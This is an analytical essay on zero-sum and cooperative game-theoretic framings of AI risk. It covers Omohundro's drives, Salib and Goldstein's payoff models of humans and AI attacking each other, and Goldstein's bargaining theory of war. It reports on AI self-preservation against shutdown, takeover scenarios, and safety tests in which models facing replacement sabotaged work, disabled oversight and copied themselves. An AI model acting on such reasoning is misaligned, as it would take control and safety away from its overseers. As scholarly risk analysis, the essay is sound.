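# Zero-sum and cooperative framings of AI risk, and whether evolved altruism undermines adversarial models of humans and AI

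## What the two framings claim, and the games behind them

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about how humans would relate to a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users do not want. In the adversarial view, the two are rivals because the AI needs resources and must keep running to reach its goal, while humans hold most of the resources and can switch it off. Each side therefore threatens the other and has some reason to act first. In the cooperative view, both sides would gain more from peace and trade than from fighting, and capable agents would recognize this. Defenders of the cooperative view often point out that natural selection, though competitive, produced animals that feed, warn and defend one another.

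The dispute draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the theory of how altruism evolved. Much of the confusion comes from the term "zero-sum", which many writers use for any hostile relation. Its technical meaning is much narrower, and two parties can have strong reasons to attack each other even when their situation is far from zero-sum.

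### The early arguments

In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) asked his audience to imagine a robot built only to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own measure shutdown is a very bad outcome and a sufficiently capable robot will try to prevent it. The robot will also try to get more space, time, free energy and matter, because they would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts along the way. The argument doesn't depend on chess or on feelings, because by an intelligent system Omohundro means only one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. He called the resulting tendencies "drives". In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects them in a system unless its designers explicitly counteract them, a qualification that is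 sometimes omitted in later retellings.

The adversarial side of the argument draws on evolution too. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, spending money and gaining nothing. Omohundro observed that competitors profit from such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection both push agents to pursue their own ends consistently. A system that could rewrite itself would also remove weaknesses that no competitor had yet found.

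The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Bostrom later drew the much stronger conclusion that the "default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the step from convergence to catastrophe, assuming an agent's basic desires are drawn at random. Rationality still biases the agent's choices, for example towards leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires, but this bias falls some way short of a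 prediction of catastrophe.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supplied the best-known image. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in a Cato Institute review, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow". The comparison concerns power and requires no hostility. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the danger to machines that pursue fixed, badly specified objectives and may take pre-emptive steps to secure them. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. In his models, such a machine has no incentive to resist being switched off, because a human who reaches for the switch probably has information the machine lacks. When the journalist Danny Fortson suggested to Russell that we are the gorillas in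 this scenario, Russell did not accept that machines must treat us as we have treated other species.

The gorilla comparison is a poor guide to the period when people can still shut down or retrain an AI system, because gorillas cannot switch humans off. During that period, each side could fear the other. Humans who expect a system to resist have a reason to shut it down early, and a system that expects early shutdown has a reason to disable the people who might do it, even if neither bears the other any ill will. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein later set out this situation as a table of payoffs.

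*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites two early objections to the drives that appeal to cooperation. Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would necessarily become ethical. Hall had argued a year earlier that powerful systems would behave well in order to gain from trade. The paper answers with a model that divides the universe into regions and gives a single agent a stock of resources and preferences over how the regions end up. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, and some course of action there yields at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. The agent then loses nothing by taking that course and may gain resources for regions it does care about, so its indifference does not protect the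 humans.

The same model allows for trade, but only while trade brings the agent more than force would. It treats humans as part of a region's condition, with no moves of their own, so it can account for what the agent would lose by fighting them only through the numbers the modeller chooses. In these terms, much of the disagreement is about how large certain payoffs are and who can respond to whom.

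### Three games

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In the tables below, each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so no outcome can be better than another for both players. In matching pennies, the textbook example, A and B each show one side of a coin. A takes B's coin if the sides match, and B takes A's if they differ.

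| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so any gain for A is an equal loss for B. The players therefore have nothing to negotiate about.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The payoffs here are the ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments.

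| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So A does better by defecting either way. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

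But the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, no outcome can be better than another for both players, but here both prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. Game theorists call this game mixed-motive because the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. It is also a social dilemma, because individually rational choices leave the group worse off than cooperation would.

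A relation is adversarial if the players have reason to harm one another, and zero-sum if no outcome is better for both of them than another. The prisoner's dilemma is adversarial but not zero-sum, because each player has reason to defect even though both would do better if both cooperated. Showing that humans and AI could both gain from peace therefore refutes the claim that they are in a zero-sum game, but not the claim that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

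Now change a single number. Let the reward for defecting against a cooperator fall from 5 to 2.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together or chase hares separately. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation (3 against 2) and defection the best reply to defection (1 against 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players do better in the first. Which one they reach depends on trust. With these payoffs, A should cooperate if A thinks B is more likely than not to cooperate. Two players who both want the stag can still end up with hares because each doubts the other, and reassurance could be enough to prevent this. Reassurance doesn't help in a single prisoner's dilemma, because a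 player who is certain that the other will cooperate has the most to gain from defecting.

### What repetition changes

The reasoning that leads to mutual defection assumes that the players meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, a player can make its future cooperation depend on whether the other cooperates now. The harshest such strategy is permanent retaliation, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

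Let *w* be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 if the players are impatient, or if there is some chance that no next round will come. Against an opponent who follows permanent retaliation, a player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

A player who defects at once earns 5, and after that 1 in every round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

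Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or *w* ≥ ½, so the next round must count at least half as much as the present one. At *w* = ½, both are worth 6. At *w* = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At *w* = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25, because the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter defection.

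This doesn't depend on kindness, since both players care only about their own payoffs. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however much the future counts. If the players are choosing between retaliating and always defecting, repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where the outcome again depends on trust. Cooperation breaks down if both players know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

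The calculation also assumes that players can see a defection, survive it and retaliate. A first strike that destroys the other side's ability to retaliate earns the attacker 5 now and no punishment later, so concern for future payoffs no longer deters it. The threat of retaliation must also be believable. Omohundro reports an idea he credits to Carl Schulman, that an AI system might give itself a preference for retribution, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and reveal that preference to deter others. Humans could not do this, because they cannot rewrite their preferences at will.

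### Three relations under one word

Writers on AI apply the term "zero-sum" to three relationships that have little to do with one another. One is between humans and AI systems, which the early arguments describe. Another is among AI systems, which may compete, bargain or work together. Cooperation among AI systems would not guarantee peace with people, since the systems could collude against their users.

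Most public attention goes to the rivalry between states or firms building AI, above all the United States and China. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how leading AI companies and their investors moved from talking about shared progress to talking about a contest that one nation must win. She calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Chinese leaders come to believe that second place means permanent subjugation, they have reason to race harder or to stop their rivals' progress by force, for example by moving against Taiwan and its chip production. Werner thinks AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage in it, but she objects to how the framing changes the other side's incentives. The former US diplomat Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, criticises the US government's plan for "winning" AI because AI development has no finish line comparable to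 a moon landing, and so offers nothing definite to win. Both may well be right about states, but states are made up of people who already trade, bargain and deter one another, so relations between states reveal little about how an AI system would treat its makers. The discussion below covers relations between humans and AI, and between AI systems.

### The argument from evolved altruism

The biological case against the adversarial view runs as follows.

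1. Evolution by natural selection is competitive: variants that reproduce more replace those that reproduce less.
2. Evolution nonetheless produced altruism, again and again.
3. So competition among self-interested agents need not end in conflict.
4. So models that treat humans and AI as adversaries are too pessimistic.

The argument can fail at several points. One is that "altruism" has two meanings. Biologists use the word for behaviour that raises another's reproductive success at a cost to one's own, whatever the motive, while in ordinary speech it means caring about another's welfare for its own sake. A worker bee can be an altruist in the biological sense without caring about anything. Another is that the competitors in step 1 are variants, ultimately of genes, while those in step 3 are agents with goals. An animal that sacrifices itself for its relatives may be spreading the genes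 it shares with them. The argument has to show that competition among genes is evidence about competition among agents.

The "need not" in step 3 is a weaker claim than the "too pessimistic" in step 4. A single case of evolved altruism would prove step 3, but step 4 needs conflict between humans and AI to be less likely than the adversarial models imply. Evolved altruism alone doesn't establish that, because evolution has also produced predators, parasites and many extinctions. An adversarial modeller can also accept step 3, since selfish players in repeated games already cooperate under some conditions and fight under others. A critic therefore has to say which assumption of which model is false.

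The argument from evolved altruism also depends on what sustained cooperation in the biological cases, and on whether it would be present between humans and AI. The obvious candidates are kinship, repeated meetings, reputation and roughly equal strength. An AI system shares no genes with people, might need to win only once, and gets its dispositions from a training process that may or may not resemble natural selection. If selection does come to act on AI systems, it is unclear which traits it would favour.

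The cooperative conclusion might be true even if this argument for it fails. Two species can both gain from living side by side without altruism, a relation biologists call mutualism, and strangers can trade without altruism too. Cooperation between humans and AI would then depend on each side having a reason to keep finding the other useful.

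## Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade could give humans and AI a reason to leave each other alone, even if neither can count on kinship or kindness. Their *Virginia Law Review* article presents what they believe is the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between humans and advanced AI. They conclude that under present law both sides would do best to attack. They argue that governments could change this by giving AI systems the private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have.

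### The players and their moves

The model applies to an AI system that has moderate power, can reason strategically, and has goals that conflict with human goals. The conflict need not be large. An owner whose AI shares 40% of their goals has a reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, which would be worth far more to them. Even well-aligned systems could end up in conflict if rival groups of people each built one to serve their own side.

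Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. Without it, a misaligned system would not anticipate its own shutdown. Salib and Goldstein cite safety tests as evidence that AI systems are acquiring this ability. In these tests, models that learned of their planned replacement introduced subtle errors into their work and tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to other servers.

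Moderate power covers a wide band around human ability. People can reliably control systems below this band, whatever the systems' goals, and the article puts GPT-4 in this group. Systems above the band could reliably overpower humanity, and might neither need people nor have reason to fear them. Law could do little about such systems, so the argument for rights does not depend on them.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner may copy, alter or delete it, and the state will back the owner against anyone who interferes. Salib and Goldstein call this the "state of nature" because the AI itself has no legal protection. Each side can choose whether to "attack", which means doing anything that keeps the other from pursuing its goals. Humans can attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. Both sides have reason to make an attack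 permanent, since a survivor may strike back. For example, an AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down would soon face a much larger group of people.

"Ignore" means not attacking. For humans, this means letting a misaligned system run on computers they could put to better use. Here are the payoffs, with the humans' first in each cell.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
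| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, if the AI ignores humans, humans get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. The AI faces the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, and both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma and therefore not zero-sum, since the two sides get 6,000 in total if neither attacks but only 2,000 if both do.

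This ordering of the payoffs follows from four assumptions. First, an attack can benefit the attacker, because the winner gets resources that the loser would have used. Second, attacking uses up weapons, causes collateral damage and risks defeat, so a one-sided attack leaves the world with a total of 5,000, compared with 6,000 under peace. Third, attackers have an advantage over defenders, so a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too (1,000 instead of 0). Fourth, a mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

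Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters here, and they acknowledge that other orders are defensible. If a one-sided attack yielded less than 3,000, the game would be a stag hunt, which they call an assurance game. If mutual attack were worse than defeat, it would be chicken, a game in which each side would rather give way than fight. An AI that cared even slightly about people would gain less by attacking them, though researchers dispute whether to expect such an AI.

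Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists often use it for conflicts without a common authority, and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty is a good reason to test a remedy against it, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI will actually face a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why rights against harm may fail

Threatening a misaligned AI with punishment would achieve little in this setting, because the AI already expects humans to delete it if they can. Humans might do better to promise it protections, such as a right not to be deleted or have its goals changed without its consent. Advocates of AI welfare have proposed similar protections on moral grounds, but Salib and Goldstein consider only whether such protections would make people safer.

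Under such rights, humans can still "exploit" the AI by making it work mostly for them, and the AI can either obey or attack. The law makes exploitation milder than destruction. In the example, this shifts 1,500 in payoff from humans to the AI when humans are hostile and the AI is not.

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit** | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

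The AI now does better to obey its exploiters (1,500) than to fight them (1,000). Humans still do better to exploit an obedient AI (3,500) than to ignore it (3,000). Exploitation and obedience therefore form the game's only equilibrium in which each side settles on a single move. Humans' safety in this equilibrium depends on treating the AI badly, because if they left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking.

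The transfer, *t*, must be between 1,000 and 2,000. The AI obeys only if *t* is more than 1,000, and humans keep exploiting only if 5,000 − *t* is more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack in the original game paid 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but *t* would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights of this kind can fail completely after a small change in the payoffs.

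That conclusion is too strong, because it leaves out equilibria in which the players randomise. The article does not work through this case. With a payoff of 3,999 and a transfer of 1,010, there is an equilibrium in which the AI attacks about 1% of the time and humans exploit it about 99% of the time, which is far better than certain war. With a transfer of 1,500, the AI attacks about a third of the time, so here too a larger transfer makes humans less safe. Still, I would not rely much on a peace in which an exploited AI gains only 10 by obeying, since a small misjudgement could end it.

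The credibility problem is more serious. Every improvement in the AI's treatment requires humans to give something up, and humans can change the law. An AI that expects them to repeal its rights has the same reason to attack as an AI without rights, and humans who foresee this have the same reason to attack first. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack before it does. Goldstein addresses this problem in a separate model of bargaining and war.

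Salib and Goldstein call these rights "roughly zero sum". The transfer itself is zero-sum, since humans lose whatever the AI gains, but the wider game is not, because both sides do better with 3,500 and 1,500 than with the 1,000 each gets from war. However, humans must keep paying for this peace and could save money by breaking their promise.

### Many small bargains

Contracts can make a promise believable. A seller might get 1 unit of value from keeping some goods, while a buyer values them at 6 and could pay 3. If they trade, each ends up with 3. But if either one performs first, the other can keep both the goods and the money. Without a court to enforce the deal, the payoffs are those of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, so neither performs and they have no reason to negotiate.

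If the contract is enforceable, the victim can sue. The court makes the cheat pay what was owed and some of the legal costs, which leaves each side with a payoff of 2 in the example.

| | Seller keeps goods | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer refuses to pay** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Keeping the contract is now each side's best choice, whatever the other does. The buyer and seller don't need to like each other or share goals, as long as they trust the court.

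A contract between humans and AI not to destroy one another would not work, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue and perhaps no court to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary bargains instead. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use on its own projects. If either side broke such a deal, the other would still exist and could take it to court.

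For this to work, the AI must be able to keep what it earns, which requires property rights. It must also be able to sue people who damage it, because otherwise an offer from a human could amount to a threat. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which used the fear of prosecution to extort money from wealthy Jewish merchants and also made foreign merchants reluctant to trade with Portugal. The rights they propose fall well short of full human rights. They think rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy would make people less safe, since an AI could use them to gain power quickly or to hide that it was doing so.

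The argument does not rely on altruism. The article cites factory farming as grounds for pessimism about human altruism towards other species. Its example of cooperation in nature is small fish that feed safely inside the mouths of larger fish by cleaning their teeth. This is mutualism, and it lasts as long as the larger fish gain more from the cleaning than they would from eating the small fish.

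### Can trade outweigh conquest?

An attack is worth 5,000 and a single bargain only 3, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack happens only once. In the combined model, each completed bargain adds 3 to both sides' totals and the game continues. If one side attacks while the other is trading, the game ends with 5,000 for the attacker and nothing for the victim. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, and the game looks like this:

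| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Salib and Goldstein point out that contract rights would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Peace would then be possible but not guaranteed, since each side must also trust the other to choose it.

How confident must they be? The article gives no figure, but its payoffs supply one. Let *X* be the total value of trade to each side, and *c* the probability that the other side trades. Trading is better when

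*cX* ≥ 5000*c* + 1000(1 − *c*), or *c* ≥ 1000 / (*X* − 4000).

At 1,667 bargains, *X* is 5,001, and a player must be 99.9% sure of the other's good intentions. At 2,000 bargains, *X* is 6,000, and 50% confidence is enough. At 3,334 bargains, the required confidence falls to about 17%. Trade therefore has to be worth a good deal more than conquest for players to choose it when they strongly suspect each other.

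Salib and Goldstein use a standard test called risk dominance. In a game like this one, it favours the move that does better when the other player is equally likely to attack or cooperate. They illustrate it in an appendix with smaller numbers: 10 for a one-sided attack, 2 each for mutual attack and 4 each for a completed bargain. They say that with three bargains, worth 12 to each player, cooperation is the only equilibrium that passes the test. But the two moves tie, because attacking yields an average of 6 ((2 + 10) / 2) and so does cooperating ((0 + 12) / 2). A fourth bargain would break the tie in favour of cooperation, so the error matters little to their general argument.

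Salib and Goldstein also suggest building trust by granting the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous. Humans could take everything such systems produce, so paying them instead would be a costly and therefore believable sign of peaceful intent.

A larger difficulty lies in how the model counts the spoils of war. Go back to the original game and suppose that peace pays 3,000 in every round, without any trade. If a successful attack pays 5,000 once and nothing afterwards, and *w* is again the weight of the next round, peace is at least as good when

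3000 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5000, or *w* ≥ 0.4.

That condition is easy to meet. But if the winner keeps earning 5,000 in every round, peace is worth 3000 / (1 − *w*) and conquest is worth 5000 / (1 − *w*), so conquest is worth more however much the future counts. In this case, repetition alone doesn't make peace the better choice. Trade would have to raise the value of peace to more than 5,000 a round for each side.

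This calculation is not in the article, where an attacker gets 5,000 in total. I think the second version is closer to the situation Salib and Goldstein describe. They say the winner could gain control of everything that survives the conflict, and surviving land, power stations and chip factories would keep producing. Each side would then have to prefer its share of a trading economy to all of an economy without the other. That might be true, but many small bargains aren't enough to show it.

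The model also leaves out discounting, the lower weight that players give to later gains. According to a footnote, discounting would generally just mean more bargains before cooperation becomes the better choice. But if each bargain counts *d* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which is at most 5,000 if *d* is 0.9994 or less. With one bargain a day, a *d* of 0.9994 is equivalent to a roughly one-in-five chance each year that the relationship ends. With many bargains a day, *d* would exceed 0.9994 much more easily, and Salib and Goldstein do envisage billions of agreements.

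Salib and Goldstein also assume that an attack replaces earlier gains. In their appendix, a player who has completed two bargains has 8 and can reach 12 by completing the third or 10 by attacking. If attackers could keep their 8 and add 10, they would end up with 18, so both players would attack in the last round, and cooperation would unravel back to the first. They acknowledge elsewhere that peace requires a game with no known final round. Such a game avoids this problem, as long as the remaining bargains are worth more than an attack.

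### What humans could still sell

People and AI could begin by trading resources, each giving up what the other values more. The gains from this trade end once they have exchanged those resources. Salib and Goldstein say the argument for AI rights then depends on human labour remaining valuable to AI.

People may stay better than AI at some tasks for a while, such as delicate physical work, but Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to disappear eventually. They then discuss comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work, so she hires Betty.

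The economist Noah Smith has made the same argument about AI, and the article builds on it. In one example, an AI's only goal is to find prime numbers. It can repair its own servers better than people can, but every hour of computing it spends on controlling repair robots is an hour not spent on primes. It might therefore trade people something for the repairs, such as a vaccine formula it can produce with little effort. This trade-off would remain however capable the AI became, because there would always be more primes to find.

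An AI could copy itself, so unlike Alice it would not be short of time. It would more likely be short of chips or energy. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. But people do need energy. An AI short of energy would do the repairs itself, since it could do them with less energy than people could, and Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion power, which would make chips the main constraint again.

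Critics of the comparative-advantage argument also object that human wages could fall below what people need to live. If Alice could prepare her tax return in three seconds, doing so would cost her only 83 cents in lost work, so she would pay Betty no more than that. Betty would still have a comparative advantage, but she couldn't live on the pay. Her pay would avoid falling only if Alice's hourly earnings rose as fast as her speed at tax returns. Salib and Goldstein come closest to this objection when they discuss energy. They argue that humans could become immensely wealthy if AI valued their work highly, but accept that this is not guaranteed.

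An AI that earns a good wage could still have reason to go to war with humans. Comparative advantage implies that an AI can gain more by trading with people than by having nothing to do with them, but peace also requires that trade be worth more to the AI than the land, energy and materials it could take by force. The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares depends on the same comparison.

The article cites evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce changes people's incentives. The groups had similar abilities, though, so the findings may not apply when one group can do all of the other's work at almost no cost.

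### An economy that already depends on AI

In the state-of-nature model, humans and AI start with no economic ties. But AI will probably do a good deal of the world's work before it becomes powerful enough to threaten anyone, so each side would lose something by destroying the other. A 2025 extension of the model changes the payoffs to reflect this. Under moderate integration, AI manages supply chains and helps run the electricity grid, while people still control the power stations and data centres.

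| Moderate integration | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 500, 500 | 3000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 4000 | 3500, 3500 |

Humans now do better by staying peaceful if the AI is peaceful (3,500 rather than 3,000). But the AI still does better by attacking, whether humans attack (500 rather than 0) or not (4,000 rather than 3,500). Humans can predict this, so their best reply is to attack too. One side's incentive to attack is therefore enough to cause a war. Because economic ties have made that war more destructive, each side now gets only 500 from it instead of 1,000.

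With deep integration, the AI also relies on people to maintain and expand its data centres and to extract raw materials, and people have grown much richer through its work.

| Deep integration | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 500, 500 | 2000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 3000 | 4000, 4000 |

Peace and mutual attack are now both equilibria, so the game has become a stag hunt without anyone granting the AI rights. Each side can also be quite suspicious of the other and still have reason to keep the peace. Humans should do so as long as they think the chance of an AI attack is below 80%, and the AI should do so as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two-thirds.

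These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much integration would be enough. The AI's dependence on humans would also have to last. An AI that relies on human repair crews has an obvious reason to build robots that could replace them. Each robot would reduce what the AI stands to lose by attacking humans, so it might keep the peace for years and then attack.

### Wealth, power and a single humanity

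The most natural worry is that an AI with property could buy weapons, political influence or the means to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference for a weak AI, which would remain under control anyway, or for an overwhelmingly powerful one, which could destroy humanity anyway. For AIs in between, they argue that war is practically certain without rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it.

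Salib and Goldstein accept that delay could be dangerous, because people might have had some chance against the original AI and none against the more powerful one it became. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the AI's rights. The law could forbid an AI to invest in weapons or to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and could require it to report how it uses its computing power. Fines would have some effect, because an AI with property has something to lose. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

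Humans could also make sure that an AI had much to lose from war. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky. A mechanism that crippled advanced chip production if an AI seized control would do the same, and it would hurt the AI far more than people.

The claim that rights can at worst delay a war assumes that humans and AI would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma. If they would instead be in a stag hunt, war is not certain without rights. An AI that grew rich under its new rights could then cause a war that might not have happened without them, so the case for granting rights is weaker than it looks in the model.

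A fair objection is that humans could vote to confiscate a very rich AI's property. Salib and Goldstein answer that foreign companies and non-citizens often lack political rights, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. I find this only partly reassuring, because a foreign company can usually take its business elsewhere and may have a government's support. An AI might have neither protection, although it could be dangerous in ways that a foreign company is not.

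Finally, the model treats "humanity" as one player, though the first advanced AI would deal with particular companies, governments and customers, each with its own interests. Salib and Goldstein defend the simplification as standard, since models of war usually treat a country as a single actor. They add that the AI side may really be a single actor, if its many copies share goals and can coordinate.

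Their own account of why humans attack makes this harder to accept. The company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit, they say, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. A company may therefore ignore a risk that humanity, acting as a single player, would take into account. The 5,000 that "humans" get from a successful attack may reflect its value to the company more than its value to humanity. If companies had to bear the risks they created, attacking would be worth less to them, and the human side might already prefer peace with a peaceful AI.

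## Goldstein's bargaining model of war between AI and humanity

In Salib and Goldstein's payoff table, each side can attack or ignore the other, but neither can make an offer. Real rivals usually can negotiate, and most of their conflicts end without violence because war would harm both sides. This shared interest in avoiding war is the strongest game-theoretic reason to expect peace between humans and AI, since it doesn't require either side to care about the other or share its goals. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies the standard bargaining theory of war to this case and argues that the usual causes of peace may well be missing.

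### Why war is a puzzle

The theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon. Scholars had often explained wars by saying that a state attacks when it expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that this leaves open the main question, which is why the two sides don't make a deal instead. If both know that fighting will bring losses, they could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance on roughly the division they expect a war to produce.

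Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. (The figures here and in the examples below are illustrative.) The AI expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and humans expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Every split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore at least as good as war for both sides.

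More generally, let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, *a* its cost of fighting and *h* the humans' cost. The AI accepts a share *x* if *x* ≥ *p* − *a*. Humans accept if 1 − *x* ≥ 1 − *p* − *h*. Both conditions hold when

*p* − *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *p* + *h*.

This range is *a* + *h* wide, the amount that war would destroy. A bargain therefore exists whenever war would destroy anything, however badly the two sides' goals conflict. Choosing a split within the range is zero-sum, but choosing between war and peace isn't, because war leaves 0.8 to share and peace leaves 1.

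Goldstein uses a variant in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, so the AI expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and humans expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.2, the range runs from 0.48 to 0.68. His manuscript mistakenly gives the upper end as the humans' value from war rather than 1 minus that value, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.

A bargain that both sides prefer to war can still be very bad for humans. If the AI were certain to win and fighting reduced its payoff by only 0.01, it would accept nothing less than 0.99. Humans could then get at most 0.01, the amount the AI would save by not fighting. Goldstein's analysis excludes such overwhelmingly powerful systems, as does the model he built with Salib.

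### Disagreement about the odds

Suppose the AI still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but humans put it at 0.3. Humans expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so they offer the AI at most 0.4. The AI demands at least 0.5, so no split satisfies both.

In this model, optimism on both sides rules out a bargain when the gap between their estimates is larger than the combined cost of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2, so they cannot agree. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, the AI would settle for 0.4 and humans would offer up to 0.5, so a bargain would be possible despite the same disagreement.

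Fearon argues that rational parties can go on disagreeing, even when they could compare what they know, because each has private information about its strength or resolve and can get a better deal by misrepresenting it. A weak AI could gain by convincing humans that it is strong, so humans have reason to doubt any AI that claims to be strong.

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, that when military strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if both sides can sign a binding treaty. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and only the AI knows which. Suppose also that each side loses 0.1 of the total stakes by fighting. A strong AI would then refuse any share below 0.8. A procedure that always ended in peace would have to give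 a weak AI just as much, because it could imitate a strong one at no risk. Humans would get at most 0.2, but they expect 0.3 from war because the AI's average chance of winning is 0.6.

Humans would do better to offer 0.2, which a weak AI accepts and a strong one rejects. They would then get 0.8 half of the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.4, but they would accept an even chance of war. Both sides would be acting rationally. Private information about how much each side minds fighting is less dangerous, because a mediator could propose a division in proportion to military strength, which both sides would accept.

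Goldstein expects AI's strength to be unusually hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over information and control of the internet, where neither has much experience, and biological weapons might be useless against machines. Developers also have little insight into how their systems will reach their goals, and a system's behaviour in testing may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

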